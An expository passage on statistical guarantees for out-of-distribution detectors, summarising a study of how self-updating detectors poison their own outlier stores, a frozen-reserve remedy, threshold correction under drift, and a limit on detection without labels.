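A different kind of certificate limits how often a detector rejects ordinary inputs. The operator keeps a reserve of ordinary inputs and ranks each new input among them by how unusual it looks. If a new ordinary input comes from the same source as the reserve, it is equally likely to take any rank. A detector that rejects only inputs ranked in the most unusual 10% therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. This guarantee requires no assumption about outliers, but it does not bound how many of them the detector will catch.

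*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) examines what happens to such guarantees when the detector updates itself. Some detectors store the most unusual inputs in each batch as examples of outliers and score later inputs by their similarity to these examples. They store a fixed share of each batch, even when it contains no outliers. Ordinary inputs that resemble the wrongly stored ones then look more like outliers, so the detector stores more of them.

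Let $\rho$ be the share of stored examples that are really ordinary inputs. In 96 combinations of data and network, the share of new examples that were wrong was close to $a + b\rho$, with $a$ about 0.05 and $b$ about 0.945. The store stops getting worse when $\rho = a + b\rho$, which gives

$$\rho = \frac{a}{1-b} \approx 0.91.$$

In the experiments, the share did exceed 90% when outliers were rare and arrived in bursts. The AUC averaged 16 points lower than that of the same detector without updates, and was 11 points lower in a repeat with new random seeds.

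Balachandran's remedy is to compare new examples only with the frozen reserve, rather than with the examples already stored. An input must look more unusual than about 99.4% of the reserve before the detector can store it. In the standard tests, at most 11% of stored examples were then wrong. With the false-alarm rate limited to 10%, the average rate was 5.6%. But the stored examples did not improve detection. On these data, the detector caught more outliers when it stored no examples and used the whole false-alarm allowance for the original score.

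A frozen detector has another weakness, because ordinary inputs also change over time. With a threshold set on training data, the average false-alarm rate was 19.4% instead of the intended 10%. Balachandran corrects the threshold using recent unlabelled inputs and a cautious estimate of the share that are outliers. If that share is at most 20%, for example, the detector may flag 8% of all inputs, because even if every flagged input were ordinary, that would be at most 10% of the ordinary ones. Across 1,695 test cases, this correction lowered the average false-alarm rate to 4.2%, while the detector caught a median of two thirds as many outliers as one with a threshold set on labelled data.

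Without labels, some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose that 5 of 100 inputs are outliers and that they look exactly like the most unusual tenth of ordinary inputs. That tenth contains 9.5 inputs on average, so 14.5 inputs in all look unusual. The data would look the same if all 100 inputs were ordinary and unusual ones had become more common. To keep false alarms at 10% in that second case, the detector can flag only 10 of the 14.5, or 69%. It therefore catches at most 69% of the outliers in the first case.

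An attacker can exploit this by making outliers resemble unusual but ordinary inputs. As Balachandran increased the strength of such an attack, the false-alarm rate and the share of wrong examples in the store did not change, but the detector caught fewer outliers. Both results follow from the design, since the certificate depends only on ordinary inputs and the attacker controls only the outliers. The attack imitated ordinary features directly and did not search for the most damaging inputs, so a determined attacker might escape detection with smaller changes.
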